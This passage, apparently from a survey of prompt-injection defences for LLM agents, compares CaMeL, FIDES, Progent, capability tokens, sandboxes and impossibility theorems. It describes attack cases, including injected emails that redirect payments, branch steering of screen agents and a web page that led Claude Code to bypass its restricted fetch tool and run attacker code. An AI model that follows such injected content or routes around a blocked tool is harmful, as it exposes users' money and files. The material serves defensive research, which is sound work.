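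where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path" and a tainted value is one that may come from an untrusted source. The plumber's program breaks this rule on its last line. CaMeLoT would return the offending path to the privileged model, which could rewrite the program to ask the user for the details. This feedback is safe because no tool has run yet, so it contains nothing from the attacker.

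The method can also enforce rules about order, such as "get approval before cutting a computer off from the network", which are awkward to write as CaMeL's separate checks. It reproduced 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo. The other six depend partly on facts available only while the program runs, such as who has access to a shared file.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, also uses labels and a quarantined model, but it doesn't need a complete program at the start. The planner chooses one step, the harness carries it out, and the planner chooses the next.

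Each FIDES label has an integrity part, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality part, which can be the set of people allowed to read the value. When the agent combines two values, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people allowed to read both may read it. If $i$ is the integrity and $R$ the set of readers,

$$(i_1, R_1) \sqcup (i_2, R_2) = \big(\text{the less trusted of } i_1 \text{ and } i_2,\; R_1 \cap R_2\big).$$

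Suppose the user and Ana may read a trusted note, and the user and the plumber may read an untrusted email. A summary of both is untrusted, and only the user may read it.

The same rule applies to the planner. Nobody can tell which words in a prompt influenced a language model's answer, so FIDES gives each answer the combined label of everything in the prompt. After a simple agent reads one email from outside, the conversation and every later tool call are untrusted, and a strict policy blocks all those calls.

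FIDES avoids this by hiding only what would lower the conversation's label. When a tool returns a result, the harness checks the label on each field. With the plumber's email, the planner might see when the email arrived, which the mail server recorded, but the harness would replace the subject and text with variables. The conversation stays trusted, so the planner's next call counts as trusted too.

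Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies:

- A tool call with consequences may go ahead only if the call and its arguments are trusted.
- A call that sends data out may go ahead only if everyone who will receive the data is among its permitted readers.

The second policy limits the damage from an injection but does not prevent one. A hijacked agent could not forward the user's mailbox to an outside address, because that address is not among the mailbox's readers.

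The label of a call can differ from the labels of its arguments. A planner that has seen only trusted text can request `send_payment` with a variable that contains an untrusted account number. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues relaxed the first policy so that payments needed only a trusted call, whatever the labels on the arguments. That rule allows legitimate payments, but it also allows payments to an account number that an attacker has changed. CaMeL's payment policy is stricter because it checks where the arguments came from. FIDES could enforce the stricter rule too, so the difference is in the policies, not in how the two systems track data.

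Costa and colleagues counted no successful injections among AgentDojo's fixed attacks when the policies were on. The benchmark flagged three, which they examined and dismissed. With the policies off, 21 injections succeeded, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and following instructions in it.

Sometimes the planner does need to know what a variable contains. Costa and colleagues give the example of an assistant that should read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting. FIDES can handle this in five steps:

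1. The harness fetches the emails and hides their text in variables.
2. The quarantined model answers whether there is a meeting request, and the software forces the answer to be yes or no.
3. The planner opens that answer.
4. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and the participants into another variable.
5. The planner creates the event without opening that variable.

To support this, FIDES adds the type of an answer to its label. A yes or no carries one bit of information, a choice from a list carries a little more, and free text can carry anything. A policy can let the agent act on a yes or no from an untrusted email but not on a sentence. The attacker can still make the answer false, so the agent might create an unwanted event, but the attacker can't fit a new instruction into one bit. The version tested on AgentDojo did not include these restricted answers.

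### Losing labels between agents

Labels protect a value only as long as they stay attached to it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed how labels can get lost when one CaMeL agent gives work to another. In their three-agent system, a coordinator took the user's request, a second agent searched a database, and a third sent messages. The user asked the system to summarize all job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

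The database agent and the coordinator ran the same programs they would have run without the attack. But the coordinator put the summary into the sentence that told the third agent what to send. As designed, that agent's privileged model treated the whole sentence as its user's request, including the attacker's order, and wrote a program with an extra call that emailed the data out. Willison's 2023 proposal had warned against feeding one model's output into another's prompt because of this risk.

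Peters-Gill and colleagues propose a remedy, multi-CaMeL, which gives agents two channels. One carries trusted instructions, and the other carries values from tools with their labels attached. The receiving agent's privileged model reads only the instructions. On an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. Attacks evidently rarely got through the gap in these tests, although an attacker who knows about it could target it.

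### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues place the dual-model pattern and CaMeL among six designs that trade some of an agent's abilities for protection. They doubt that any general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which narrower agents would still be useful.

| Pattern | How it works | Tasks it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Anything that requires reading, including the plumber's bill |
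| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls first and fills in details as it reads | Tasks where an early result determines the next action |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a narrow answer, which other software or another model combines with the rest | Tasks that need several documents read together |
| Dual model | The planner handles untrusted values only as variables | Tasks where the planner has to read a value to know what to do |
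| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Tasks whose steps and branches nobody can write in advance |
| Context minimisation | The software turns the request into something like a database query, then removes the request before the model replies | Replies that depend on details the query left out |

Unlike the other five, context minimisation is meant for injections in the user's own message, for example when a customer tries to talk a sales chatbot into a large discount.

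The patterns also differ in which attacks they still allow. An assistant that plans first might commit to two harmless commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection in a file could still make it find confidential documents and move them to a public folder without departing from the plan. Under map-reduce, a model looks at each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can then at most get itself misclassified as an invoice, which the attacker could also have achieved by writing a fake one.

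The restrictions can make an agent's work considerably worse. An agent that answers questions from a database normally looks at the results of its first query and tries again if they don't answer the question. If no model may read the results, the agent has to get the query right the first time. For a programming assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a quarantined model convert outside documentation into a strict list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. The assistant then loses all the explanations and examples. Willison doubts that even this is safe, since a function name that reads like an order to delete files can fit in 30 characters.

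### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

The most serious objection to fixed plans is that they prevent the agent from responding to what it learns. Xiang and colleagues give the example of an agent fetching last week's sales from a billing service. The planned request fails because the service has moved to a new address. An ordinary agent would look up the new address and continue, while one with a fixed plan can only fail or repeat the same request. Debugging a program is even harder to plan in advance, because each error message determines which file to look at next, and each repair can produce a new error.

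The policies have the same problem. A developer who asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing can't list in advance every log file the agent will need to open.

Xiang and colleagues think benchmarks have hidden this weakness, because only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a new plan or a new policy. By Costa and colleagues' classification, about a fifth of the tasks depend on data in some way. The two counts are compatible, because a planner can often predict that a result will matter and write a branch for it in advance. If the email might be a receipt for a bill already paid, CaMeL's program could have the quarantined model classify it as a bill or a receipt, and pay only if it is a bill. As Peters-Gill and colleagues point out, untrusted data can determine which branch of a CaMeL program runs but cannot add a new one.

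Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this enough for an email and calendar assistant, where the choice and order of actions should rarely depend on untrusted data. That seems right for most routine tasks. It works poorly for debugging, where nobody can list the branches in advance and the agent has to choose each step based on what it finds.

### Planning for a screen nobody has seen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version of CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents seem like the worst case because they normally take a screenshot after every action to decide where to click next, so the planner constantly reads whatever is on the page, including advertisements and comments. In this version, the privileged model instead writes one large program before it sees anything on the screen.

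The program repeats a cycle of observing, verifying and acting. A quarantined model that can read images describes the screen. Another call compares the description with something the planner expected, such as a cookie consent notice, and returns yes or no. The interpreter then follows the matching branch. To click a button, the program gets the button's coordinates from the quarantined model and uses them without showing them to the planner.

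The programs become very long. They averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for AgentDojo plans, and about half of each program consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used. On 60 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, the system succeeded within three attempts on 18 per cent of tasks with generic planning instructions and on 58 per cent with the detailed ones.

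These results show that screen work is more predictable than it looks, but they slightly overstate how well the method works. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the screen, the system completed 57 per cent of 109 tasks when it had five attempts at each, and 28 per cent on the first attempt. Foerster and colleagues also report that one small model did up to 19 per cent better with the defence than without it, but that figure is based on the best of three attempts. With one attempt, its success rate was about 22 per cent, slightly below the 24.4 per cent it achieved without the defence.

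The attacker cannot add an action to the program but can still mislead the model that describes the screen. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their demonstration, the agent mistook an advertisement for a cookie notice, followed the branch for dismissing such notices and ended up on a site the attacker had chosen. They tried to prevent this by comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and by asking a second model, but their attacks got past both checks.

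CaMeL's policies offer little help here. A rule for `send_payment` can refer to a recipient, but a click is only a pair of coordinates, and the same click could close a window or confirm a purchase. Foerster and colleagues suggest translating clicks into meaningful actions that a policy could assess, but this has not yet been done.

### Replanning without reading the attacker's text

Another reply to the objection is to let the plan change but limit what the planner learns about why. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) applies this to systems in which a coordinator gives subtasks to several agents, some of which may be malicious. Ordinarily, an agent that fails explains the problem in its own words, and the explanation can contain instructions for the planner. In Kaer, the agent can only pick a reason from a fixed list. The planner then receives a standard description of that failure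 and a set of permitted repairs. It may change only uncompleted steps, and the new plan must satisfy the same policies as the old one.

Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on their own benchmark, in which every task requires a new plan. They compared it with ControlValve, which restricts agents to a set of paths fixed at the start, and with Magentic-One, which has no defence. The table gives results for two OpenAI models:

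| System | Attacks blocked, GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks blocked, GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 35.0% | 47.8% |
| ControlValve | 69.8% | 80.4% |
| Kaer | 92.3% | 88.0% |

Kaer also completed more ordinary tasks than ControlValve, 64.3 against 54.3 per cent on the first model and 65.7 against 34.3 per cent on the second. Most of the attacks that still worked came through the agents' results, which Kaer passes on without checking. Adding a check by a language model raised the share of blocked attacks to 96.8 per cent on both models, but that check has to read the untrusted results, so it could be misled.

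A fixed list of report values limits the number of plans an attacker can cause. If a report can have eight values, for example, three reports in a row can form only 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 sequences. The limit is useful only if none of the resulting plans is harmful, which is why Kaer also needs its policies. The list also restricts honest agents. In the billing service example, an agent could report that the service was unavailable but could not report the new address.

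Two other designs let an ordinary agent read everything, then check its actions against a separate plan. In *PlanGuard* (2026), an isolated planner produces a set of expected actions from only the user's request and the tool descriptions. The software blocks calls to any tool outside this set. If the tool is expected but its arguments are not, a language model decides whether the call fits the user's intention. This is easier to add to an existing agent, but it would still block a tool the agent legitimately discovered it needed.

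*ActGuard* (2026) starts from the same criticism of complete plans and has the agent predict only one step ahead. When the agent chooses an action, it also names the tools it might need next, before seeing the action's result. If it then calls a tool it did not name, an audit takes the mismatch into account but does not automatically block the call, so the agent can change course. However, the agent bases each prediction on its history, which may already contain an injection from an earlier step.

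In a position paper that reports no experiments, Xiang and colleagues propose letting a language model judge changes to the plan while restricting what it sees. For the billing service, the model would receive the old address, the proposed new one and the current plan in a fixed format, but not the web page that suggested the change. They also propose having the agent write out each instruction it intends to follow, so that software can search the prompt for the instruction's source. The software could then block instructions from outside or ask the user about them, which would make delegated authority an explicit part of the design. They accept that a system that relies partly on a model's judgment cannot offer a complete formal guarantee. They aim to make simple injections fail and successful attacks require real knowledge and effort.

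## Restricting tool outputs and tool permissions

Fixed plans and labelled data usually require developers to rebuild the agent around a new planner or interpreter. A less ambitious approach keeps the ordinary agent loop and limits the tools. An attacker's text normally reaches the agent through a tool result, and the agent affects the outside world through tool calls, so a developer can restrict what each result may contain and what each call may do. Tool calls are also easy to check, as Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent*. Unlike the model's reasoning, which is free text, a tool call has a name and typed arguments that software can compare with exact rules.

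### Reducing results to typed fields

To pay the plumber, the assistant needs an account number, an amount and perhaps a due date, but `read_email` returns the whole message. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, observe that tools often return much more than the agent needs. An agent looking for someone's email address may receive the full contact record, including a comments field where an attacker can write anything. Their defence works in four steps:

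1. When the agent chooses a tool, a language model states what data it expects back, in what format and within what limits. A date might have to follow the pattern YYYY-MM-DD, and an age might have to lie between 0 and 120.
2. The harness runs the tool.
3. The language model extracts the data that fits the description, and the agent never receives the rest.
4. If the agent needs a long passage, such as an email to summarise, the software first shows the passage to a model to see whether it responds with a tool call. If it does, the model removes the parts that triggered the call.

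On AgentDojo, the strongest of three fixed attacks succeeded 22 to 30 per cent of the time against three undefended models and at most 0.53 per cent of the time with the full defence. However, the defended agents completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

Extraction is vulnerable because the language model doing it has to read the attacker's text. Developers can reduce this risk by having ordinary code check that each extracted value has the right type, but a misled model could still return a false value of that type.

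How much an attacker can say through such a value depends on the field. A field with $N$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information. For the plumber's bill, the fields might compare like this:

| What the agent receives | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A reference to the email, such as `$VAR1` | 1 | 0 |
| "Bill" or "receipt" | 2 | 1 |
| A due date in the next 90 days | 90 | 6.5 |
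| An amount up to 500 euros, in cents | 50,000 | 15.6 |
| An 18-digit account number | 10¹⁸ | 60 |
| A payment note of 140 letters and spaces | 27¹⁴⁰ | 666 |

An instruction to forward the mailbox fits in the payment note but not in any of the other fields. Typed fields therefore work well against tool hijacks, as long as none of them accepts free text.

These restrictions do much less against argument manipulation, because the number of bits doesn't measure the possible harm. Sixty bits are enough to name the attacker's bank account, and 15.6 bits are enough to change an amount from 180 euros to 499.99. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence misses such attacks, because the agent never calls an unexpected tool.

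Making the assistant choose from a fixed list can limit the harm an attacker causes. If the assistant may pay only the eight people the user has paid before, the account field holds only three bits of information, and an attacker can at worst send the money to another of those eight people. The first payment to anyone else, such as a new plumber, would then need a different procedure.

Passing untrusted data by reference, as in the dual-model pattern, protects the agent's choice of action but not the payment itself, because the bank still receives the full account number.

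### Filtering text that has to stay text

Some tasks, such as summarising an email, require an assistant to read free text and not just fields like dates and numbers. For these tasks, developers can use a filter that tries to remove injected instructions and keep the rest. DataFilter, for example, is a model that reads the user's instruction together with the outside text and removes whatever looks injected.

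In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue that a filter also needs to know what the agent is for. A security agent may have good reason to analyse the text of an injection, but a travel agent has no reason to follow it. Their filter rewrites the input using a profile of each agent, built from company policy and the agent's role and configuration. It protected the agent in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 78 per cent for DataFilter, with similar benign utility.

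That still leaves 15 per cent. A filter's mistakes also do more harm than a type check's, because an instruction that the filter misses reaches the agent in the attacker's own words.

### Permissions for each task

Restrictions on tool calls follow least privilege, an old rule of computer security that a program should get only the permissions its task requires. Agents often break this rule. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), plugins for current personal agents inherit all of their agent's privileges when they load, so a plugin that needs one configuration file can read every file the agent can. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) proposes giving each task to a short-lived agent that receives only the data the task needs.

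Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, is a language for writing such permissions down. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under certain conditions. If the user has supplied the plumber's account number and said that the bill should be under 200 euros, the policy might be, in simplified form:

```
allow read_email    when sender == "plumber"
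allow send_payment  when recipient == user_supplied_account
                     and amount <= 200
```

Software blocks any call that no rule allows and returns the reason to the agent, so that the agent can try something else. No rule mentions `forward_email`, so the tool hijack fails. The limit on the amount also stops an injection that changes 180 euros to 1,800, which CaMeL's payment policy would have allowed.

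Nobody can write a new policy by hand for every errand, so a language model writes the first one from the user's request and the list of tools. At that point it has read nothing from outside. As the agent works, the model can propose changes based on what the tools return, and these proposals may be under the attacker's influence. Progent therefore compares the old policy $P$ with the proposed policy $P'$. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that $P$ allows, the software accepts the change automatically only when

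$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. A solver makes the comparison. Solvers are programs that prove whether any values satisfy a set of conditions, so persuasive wording doesn't affect the result.

Suppose the user has not supplied an account number. The first policy might allow only `read_email`. After reading the bill, the model proposes allowing a payment of 180 euros to the account printed on it, and the software requires approval for this change. If an injection causes the model to propose allowing `forward_email` too, that also requires approval.

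The guarantee applies only to changes that expand permissions. If the first policy had allowed payments to any account, an injection could cause the model to narrow it to the attacker's account, and the software would accept the change because it adds no new permission. The policy would then block payments to the honest plumber.

Progent lowered attack success from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. In these runs, Shi and colleagues set the software to approve every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore did not contribute to the low rate, which depended on the language model writing sensible policies despite the injections. The rate was 2.5 per cent when the first policy was left unchanged throughout. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion.

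*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises both ways of writing the policies, because people make mistakes when they write them by hand and a model that updates them can itself be misled by an injection. The paper suggests having a separate, isolated model evaluate the updates. Progent's comparison addresses part of this criticism, since a misled model can propose a bad permission but can't grant it, though someone still has to decide which expansions are reasonable.

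### Approval by the user

The user usually has to decide whether to approve an expansion of the agent's permissions. Only 6 per cent of the policy updates in Progent's AgentDojo tests expanded permissions, so users would see few requests and be less tempted to approve them unread.

The content of the request also matters. A user who has just asked the assistant to pay a bill will probably say yes to "Allow a payment?". The user has something to check if the request shows the account number, that the number came from an email, and that the user has never paid this account before.

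The approval should also apply only to what the user saw. *L3M* (2026), a harness for agents that write and run programs, doesn't let the same agent both write and run a program. It also ties each approval to the program's exact bytes, so any later change invalidates the approval. Payments could work the same way, so that approval to send 180 euros to one account doesn't carry over to the next call.

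### Capability tokens

These checks are simplest when one harness controls all the tools. If the assistant passes the payment to a second agent, perhaps one that another company runs, the second agent has to receive the permission along with the task. A capability token, an unforgeable credential that permits only a specified action, is designed for this purpose.

The usual alternative to a capability token is an access list, on which a service records who may use it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) argues that tokens are easier to scale when agents may exist only briefly, because the service can check the token itself. *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) connects tokens with the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with broad authority misuses it on behalf of someone who has none. An assistant that has access to the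 user's bank login while reading a stranger's email is open to this problem.

A capability token gives its holder permission to act, whereas a capability label in CaMeL only describes a piece of data. An agent can't make a payment without permission to use the bank, even if the account number is correctly labelled. An agent with a valid payment token could still pay the attacker if the token allows any recipient.

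### How a holder narrows a token

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a token for cloud services that its holder can restrict before passing it on. The design also suits agents that delegate work. It relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, or recover the key from the code.

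Suppose the bank holds the secret key $K$ and issues the assistant a token for payments with the identifier $id$. The assistant adds two conditions, known as caveats, before giving the token to a payments agent:

$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, id)$$
$$s_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_0, \text{"recipient = the plumber's account"})$$
$$s_2 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_1, \text{"amount at most 180 euros"})$$

The assistant passes on the identifier, both conditions and $s_2$, but keeps $s_0$ and $s_1$ to itself. The payments agent can add another condition, such as an expiry time, by using $s_2$ as the next key. It can't remove the amount limit, because it would need $s_1$ to produce a valid code without that condition. When the payment request arrives, the bank recalculates the whole chain from $K$ and checks that the request meets every condition. Neither agent has to contact the bank to narrow the token.

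A condition can also require proof from a third party. For example, the bank might require confirmation from an app in which the user approves payments. Payments would then need the user's approval even if the attacker had taken over both agents.

Only a service that knows $K$ can check a macaroon. Biscuit, a newer design, uses public-key signatures instead, so any service with the issuer's public key can check the token. A holder narrows the token's permissions by adding a signed block of restrictions. In an example from the Eclipse Foundation's *Biscuit authentication and authorization token*, a token for reading and writing several files grows from 249 to 385 bytes when it is restricted to reading one of them. Biscuits can have an expiry date, but cancelling one early requires a separate record of cancelled tokens.

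### Systems that issue tokens to agents

*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) uses macaroons in systems where several agents share a task. Before any agent starts, a central server compares the user's question with a list of available permissions and puts the most relevant ones into a token. For a question about a project leader's salary, the token would allow agents to read project and personnel records. Each agent then restricts the token further before passing it to the next. This was 30 times faster than a standard method in which agents ask the server for a new token at every step. For about 10 per cent of requests, the server missed at least one permission the task needed.

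Suresh and Gao's AgentCap issues a new token for each approved tool call. In its policy for AgentDojo's bank, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and works for one payment. Before issuing the token, AgentCap checks that the agent has completed required earlier steps, such as looking up the balance, and that the recipient appears in trusted text. This second check uses provenance to decide whether to issue a token. It would refuse an account number found only in the plumber's email and accept one that the user had typed. The example policy protects the recipient but not the amount, and CaMeL's policy has the same gap.

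On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, AgentCap lowered the attack success rate from 45.6 to 5.1 per cent for GPT-4o and from 33.2 per cent to zero for GPT-5.4. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o either changed only the agent's written answer, changed an argument that the policy did not protect, or supplied a value through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

Suresh and Gao also report that GPT-4o completed 78.4 per cent of ordinary tasks with AgentCap and 68.0 per cent with Progent. But the comparison favours AgentCap, because they wrote its policies themselves after reading descriptions of the benchmark's tasks, while a language model wrote Progent's policies during the runs.

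AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30 per cent after every refused call. After three refusals the score is 0.27, and the software withdraws all the agent's permissions. This contains a hijacked agent quickly, but it also lets an attacker who can provoke three refused calls stop the agent from working.

Other projects use similar credentials. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) gives a privileged token to the agent that handles trusted data and a weaker one to the agent that reads untrusted data. *AIP* (2026) uses Biscuit tokens when one agent delegates to another, and notes that Google DeepMind has proposed macaroon-based tokens for the same purpose but has not released an implementation.

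### Sandboxes and limits on destinations

Rules that allow or block tools by name work well for `send_payment`, which does one thing, but not for a coding agent's command line, where a single command can read files, contact a website or start another program. For coding agents, developers use sandboxes, which restrict the files and network connections a program can access, whatever command the agent gives.

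L3M strictly limits what its agents can access when they build software. One stage downloads the packages the software needs and takes only public lists of those packages as input. The stages that build and run the software have no network access, and the running program can write only to a new folder. Malicious code hidden in a package might still run, but it could not send the user's files to anyone.

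Many agents need internet access, but developers can limit which sites they reach. A web address can carry data, so an injection could make an agent leak a secret just by opening a page on the attacker's site. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic guards against this in the Claude chatbot by letting the page-reading tool `web_fetch` open only addresses that the user typed or that Claude's search tool returned. Willison thought well of this design, but Ayush Paul found a hole in it in July 2026. OpenAI added a "lockdown mode" to ChatGPT in June 2026 to counter the same kind of attack.

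### Claude Code and the unguarded route

In August 2026 Anthropic made Auto Mode the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode a classifier allows or blocks actions, so the user no longer has to approve each one. Anthropic had hired an outside company to test the system with 72 injection scenarios, ten times each, and no attack succeeded against its Opus 5 model.

Later that month, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger (writing as wunderwuzzi, 2026), described an attack that began with a request to summarise a web page. The website made Claude Code's restricted page-reading tool fail. The agent then turned to a general command-line tool, without being told to, and downloaded files from the site. While working on them, it ran the attacker's code. Rehberger tried three versions of the attack five times each, and they succeeded 60 to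 80 per cent of the time, according to The Next Web's *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (2026). Fifteen runs are too few for a precise rate, but they show that the earlier score of zero did not extend to an attack designed for this agent.

Anthropic replied, in Rehberger's paraphrase, that Auto Mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and does not guarantee security. Willison notes that in a few runs the classifier made things worse by blocking the command Claude used to try to stop the malicious program.

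Willison also accepts a reader's objection that this was not a classic prompt injection, since the model never obeyed an instruction from the website. Each of its steps was a plausible way to finish the user's task. Training a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text would therefore have helped little.

*Defending Your Agents Against Adversarial Trajectory Guidance (And Other Gnarly Things)* (fatherlinux, 2026) did not reproduce the result. It tested a harmless imitation of the attack eight times against Opus 5, which downloaded the files in six runs but never executed the planted code. The developer then replaced the page-reading tool's ordinary error with a warning against trying other tools. With the warning, the agent did not turn to the command line, and nothing was left on the disk to inspect. This is a useful improvement, but it works only as long as the model follows the warning.

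Rehberger recommends running unattended coding agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access, monitoring them, and keeping passwords and personal folders out of their reach. A network limit in the sandbox applies to both the page-reading tool and the command line, so if one fails, the other doesn't offer a less restricted route. Permission systems can also be bypassed if an agent has a route they don't check. Even the strictest rule for `send_payment` won't protect the user's money if the assistant can also log in to the bank through a browser. Progent can run as a separate program between an agent and its external tools, but then it can't check the agent's built-in tools. AgentCap's guarantee assumes that every call passes through its gateway.

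## What each kind of separation can guarantee

Security guarantees usually depend on conditions, as AgentCap's does, so it matters what each defence assumes and whether an outsider can check it. Some researchers argue that a defence inside the model cannot guarantee anything, and Pant and colleagues present this argument as a theorem.

### The inseparability theorem

In June 2026 Pant and colleagues set out to prove that ordinary language models cannot prevent prompt injection perfectly. The theorem concerns a model's control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, which tools to call and what to write to memory. They define a property called semantic-faithful control, which requires that two untrusted texts with the same meaning lead to the same control decisions. If $s$ is the trusted instructions, $u$ and $u'$ are untrusted texts, and $D$ gives the probability of each control decision,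 the property is

$$u \equiv u' \;\Longrightarrow\; D(s, u) = D(s, u').$$

For example, rewriting the plumber's bill in base64 must not change whether the assistant calls `send_payment`. This requirement is weaker than noninterference because the decision may still depend on what the bill means.

The theorem applies to models that meet three conditions:

1. The model processes trusted and untrusted text through the same computation.
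2. No mechanism beyond the attacker's reach keeps the two apart.
3. The control decisions come from this shared computation.

The proof first considers how well anyone could tell where text came from by looking at a hidden state. Suppose trusted and untrusted text are equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV}), \qquad \mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_z |p(z) - q(z)|,$$

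where $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ are the probabilities of hidden state $z$ for trusted and untrusted text. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose there are only three possible states:

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted text | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Untrusted text | 10% | 20% | 70% |

The distance is ½ × (0.6 + 0 + 0.6) = 0.6, so the error rate is ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2. The best strategy achieves this rate by guessing "trusted" for A and "untrusted" for C, and tossing a coin for B.

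The second part of the proof is about training. An attacker can write the same instruction in endless ways, using other languages, encodings or meaningless extra characters. Training covers only a finite number of these, and correct behaviour on them doesn't determine what the model does with the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism within the shared computation can guarantee semantic-faithful control.

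### What the theorem leaves open

The proof assumes that the hidden states of trusted and untrusted text overlap. They do overlap at the input of an ordinary model, where the word "forward" has the same vector in the request and in the email. But later layers also use the surrounding tags, and this could separate the states. Pant and colleagues reply that attackers can forge tags, but a well-written harness prevents this by turning imitation tags into ordinary tokens.

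To measure the overlap in Llama 3.1 8B, they also computed a distance called maximum mean discrepancy, which was 0.61 at the input, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at layer 31. However, the error formula uses a different distance, and a moderate maximum mean discrepancy doesn't show that two distributions overlap. For example, if every number in a trusted state ended in an even digit and every number in an untrusted state ended in an odd digit, the states could be extremely close together and still perfectly distinguishable. The measurement also compared developers' prompts with users' chat messages, which differ in content as well as source.

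Even if a model could identify the source of every input perfectly, it might still follow an injected instruction. Pant and colleagues exempt ASIDE from their theorem because its rotated embeddings mark the source in a way an attacker cannot forge. Yet injections still succeeded 28.1 per cent of the time in one of ASIDE's own tests. A possible reason, given in *Origin Is All You Need*, is that nothing in a standard model guarantees that a signal about the source survives through the later layers. A 20 per cent error in guessing the source also doesn't mean that 20 per cent of attacks succeed, since something else may stop the model from forwarding a mailbox.

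Semantic-faithful control is also a poor proxy for security against injections. A model can satisfy it and still forward the mailbox whenever an email contains an instruction to do so, as long as the language or encoding of the instruction makes no difference. A model that never obeys injections can also violate it, for example because it can't decode a bill in base64.

The last step of the proof concludes that the property fails because training cannot certify it, which does not follow. A model that had learned never to call a tool, refuse a request or write to memory would be useless as an agent, but it would make the same control decisions for every text. It would therefore satisfy the property while meeting the theorem's conditions. The argument does support the weaker conclusion that training on a finite set of examples cannot by itself guarantee how a model will treat every injection.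 *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly describes most current attempts to separate instructions from data as best-effort heuristics.

According to the paper, the theorem does not apply to models with hard attention masks, models with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, or systems in which an external policy engine makes the control decisions. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer enforced boundaries, whether inside or outside the model, over learned ones.

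Another impossibility result applies to both families of defence. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) considers an agent that receives exactly the same information in two situations, one where an action is appropriate and one where it is not. The plumber might really have changed banks, or an attacker might have sent the same email from the plumber's account. The agent must pay with the same probability $p$ in both cases, so it fails to pay the honest plumber with probability $1 - p$ and pays the attacker with probability $p$. The probabilities of these two errors always add up to 1. The agent can reduce this total only with more information, such as confirmation from a trusted source. The theorem doesn't show that every agent will face such a pair of situations.

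### What a hard mask can prove

A hard attention mask can provide exact noninterference, and the proof is short. Suppose the plumber's email occupies a span $S$ of the prompt. In every layer and head, the mask prevents tokens outside $S$ from attending to tokens inside it. Take two emails, $e$ and $e'$, with the same number of tokens. The claim is that every hidden state outside the span is the same for both:

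$$h_i^{(\ell)}(r, e) = h_i^{(\ell)}(r, e') \quad \text{for every } i \notin S \text{ and every layer } \ell.$$

The proof is by induction over the layers:

1. Before the first layer, a token's state depends only on the token and its position. Outside the span, both are the same in the two prompts.
2. Suppose the states outside the span match after layer $\ell$. In the next layer, each outside token computes its query from its own state and takes keys and values only from other outside tokens. All of these match, so the result of attention matches. The rest of the layer processes each token separately, so the new states match too.
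3. The claim therefore holds after every layer.

The model computes the next token's probabilities from the last hidden state, which is outside the span, so they are the same for both emails. The new token is also outside the span, so the same argument applies to the longer prompt. Changing the email therefore cannot change the probability of any response or tool call.

This proof holds regardless of the model's weights or how persuasive the email is. It assumes that attention is the only way information passes between tokens, and that the two emails have the same length, because a longer email would shift the positions of later tokens. The proof's second step does not hold for the learned gates of Shilov and colleagues, which can weaken attention but never reduce it to zero.

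*What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) confirmed on ten models that when every path out of a span is blocked, changing the span's content leaves all activations outside it bit-for-bit identical.

But the assistant can no longer use the email, because its tool call has to come from tokens outside the span, and none of them can contain the account number. Overwriting every contaminated hidden state has the same drawback.

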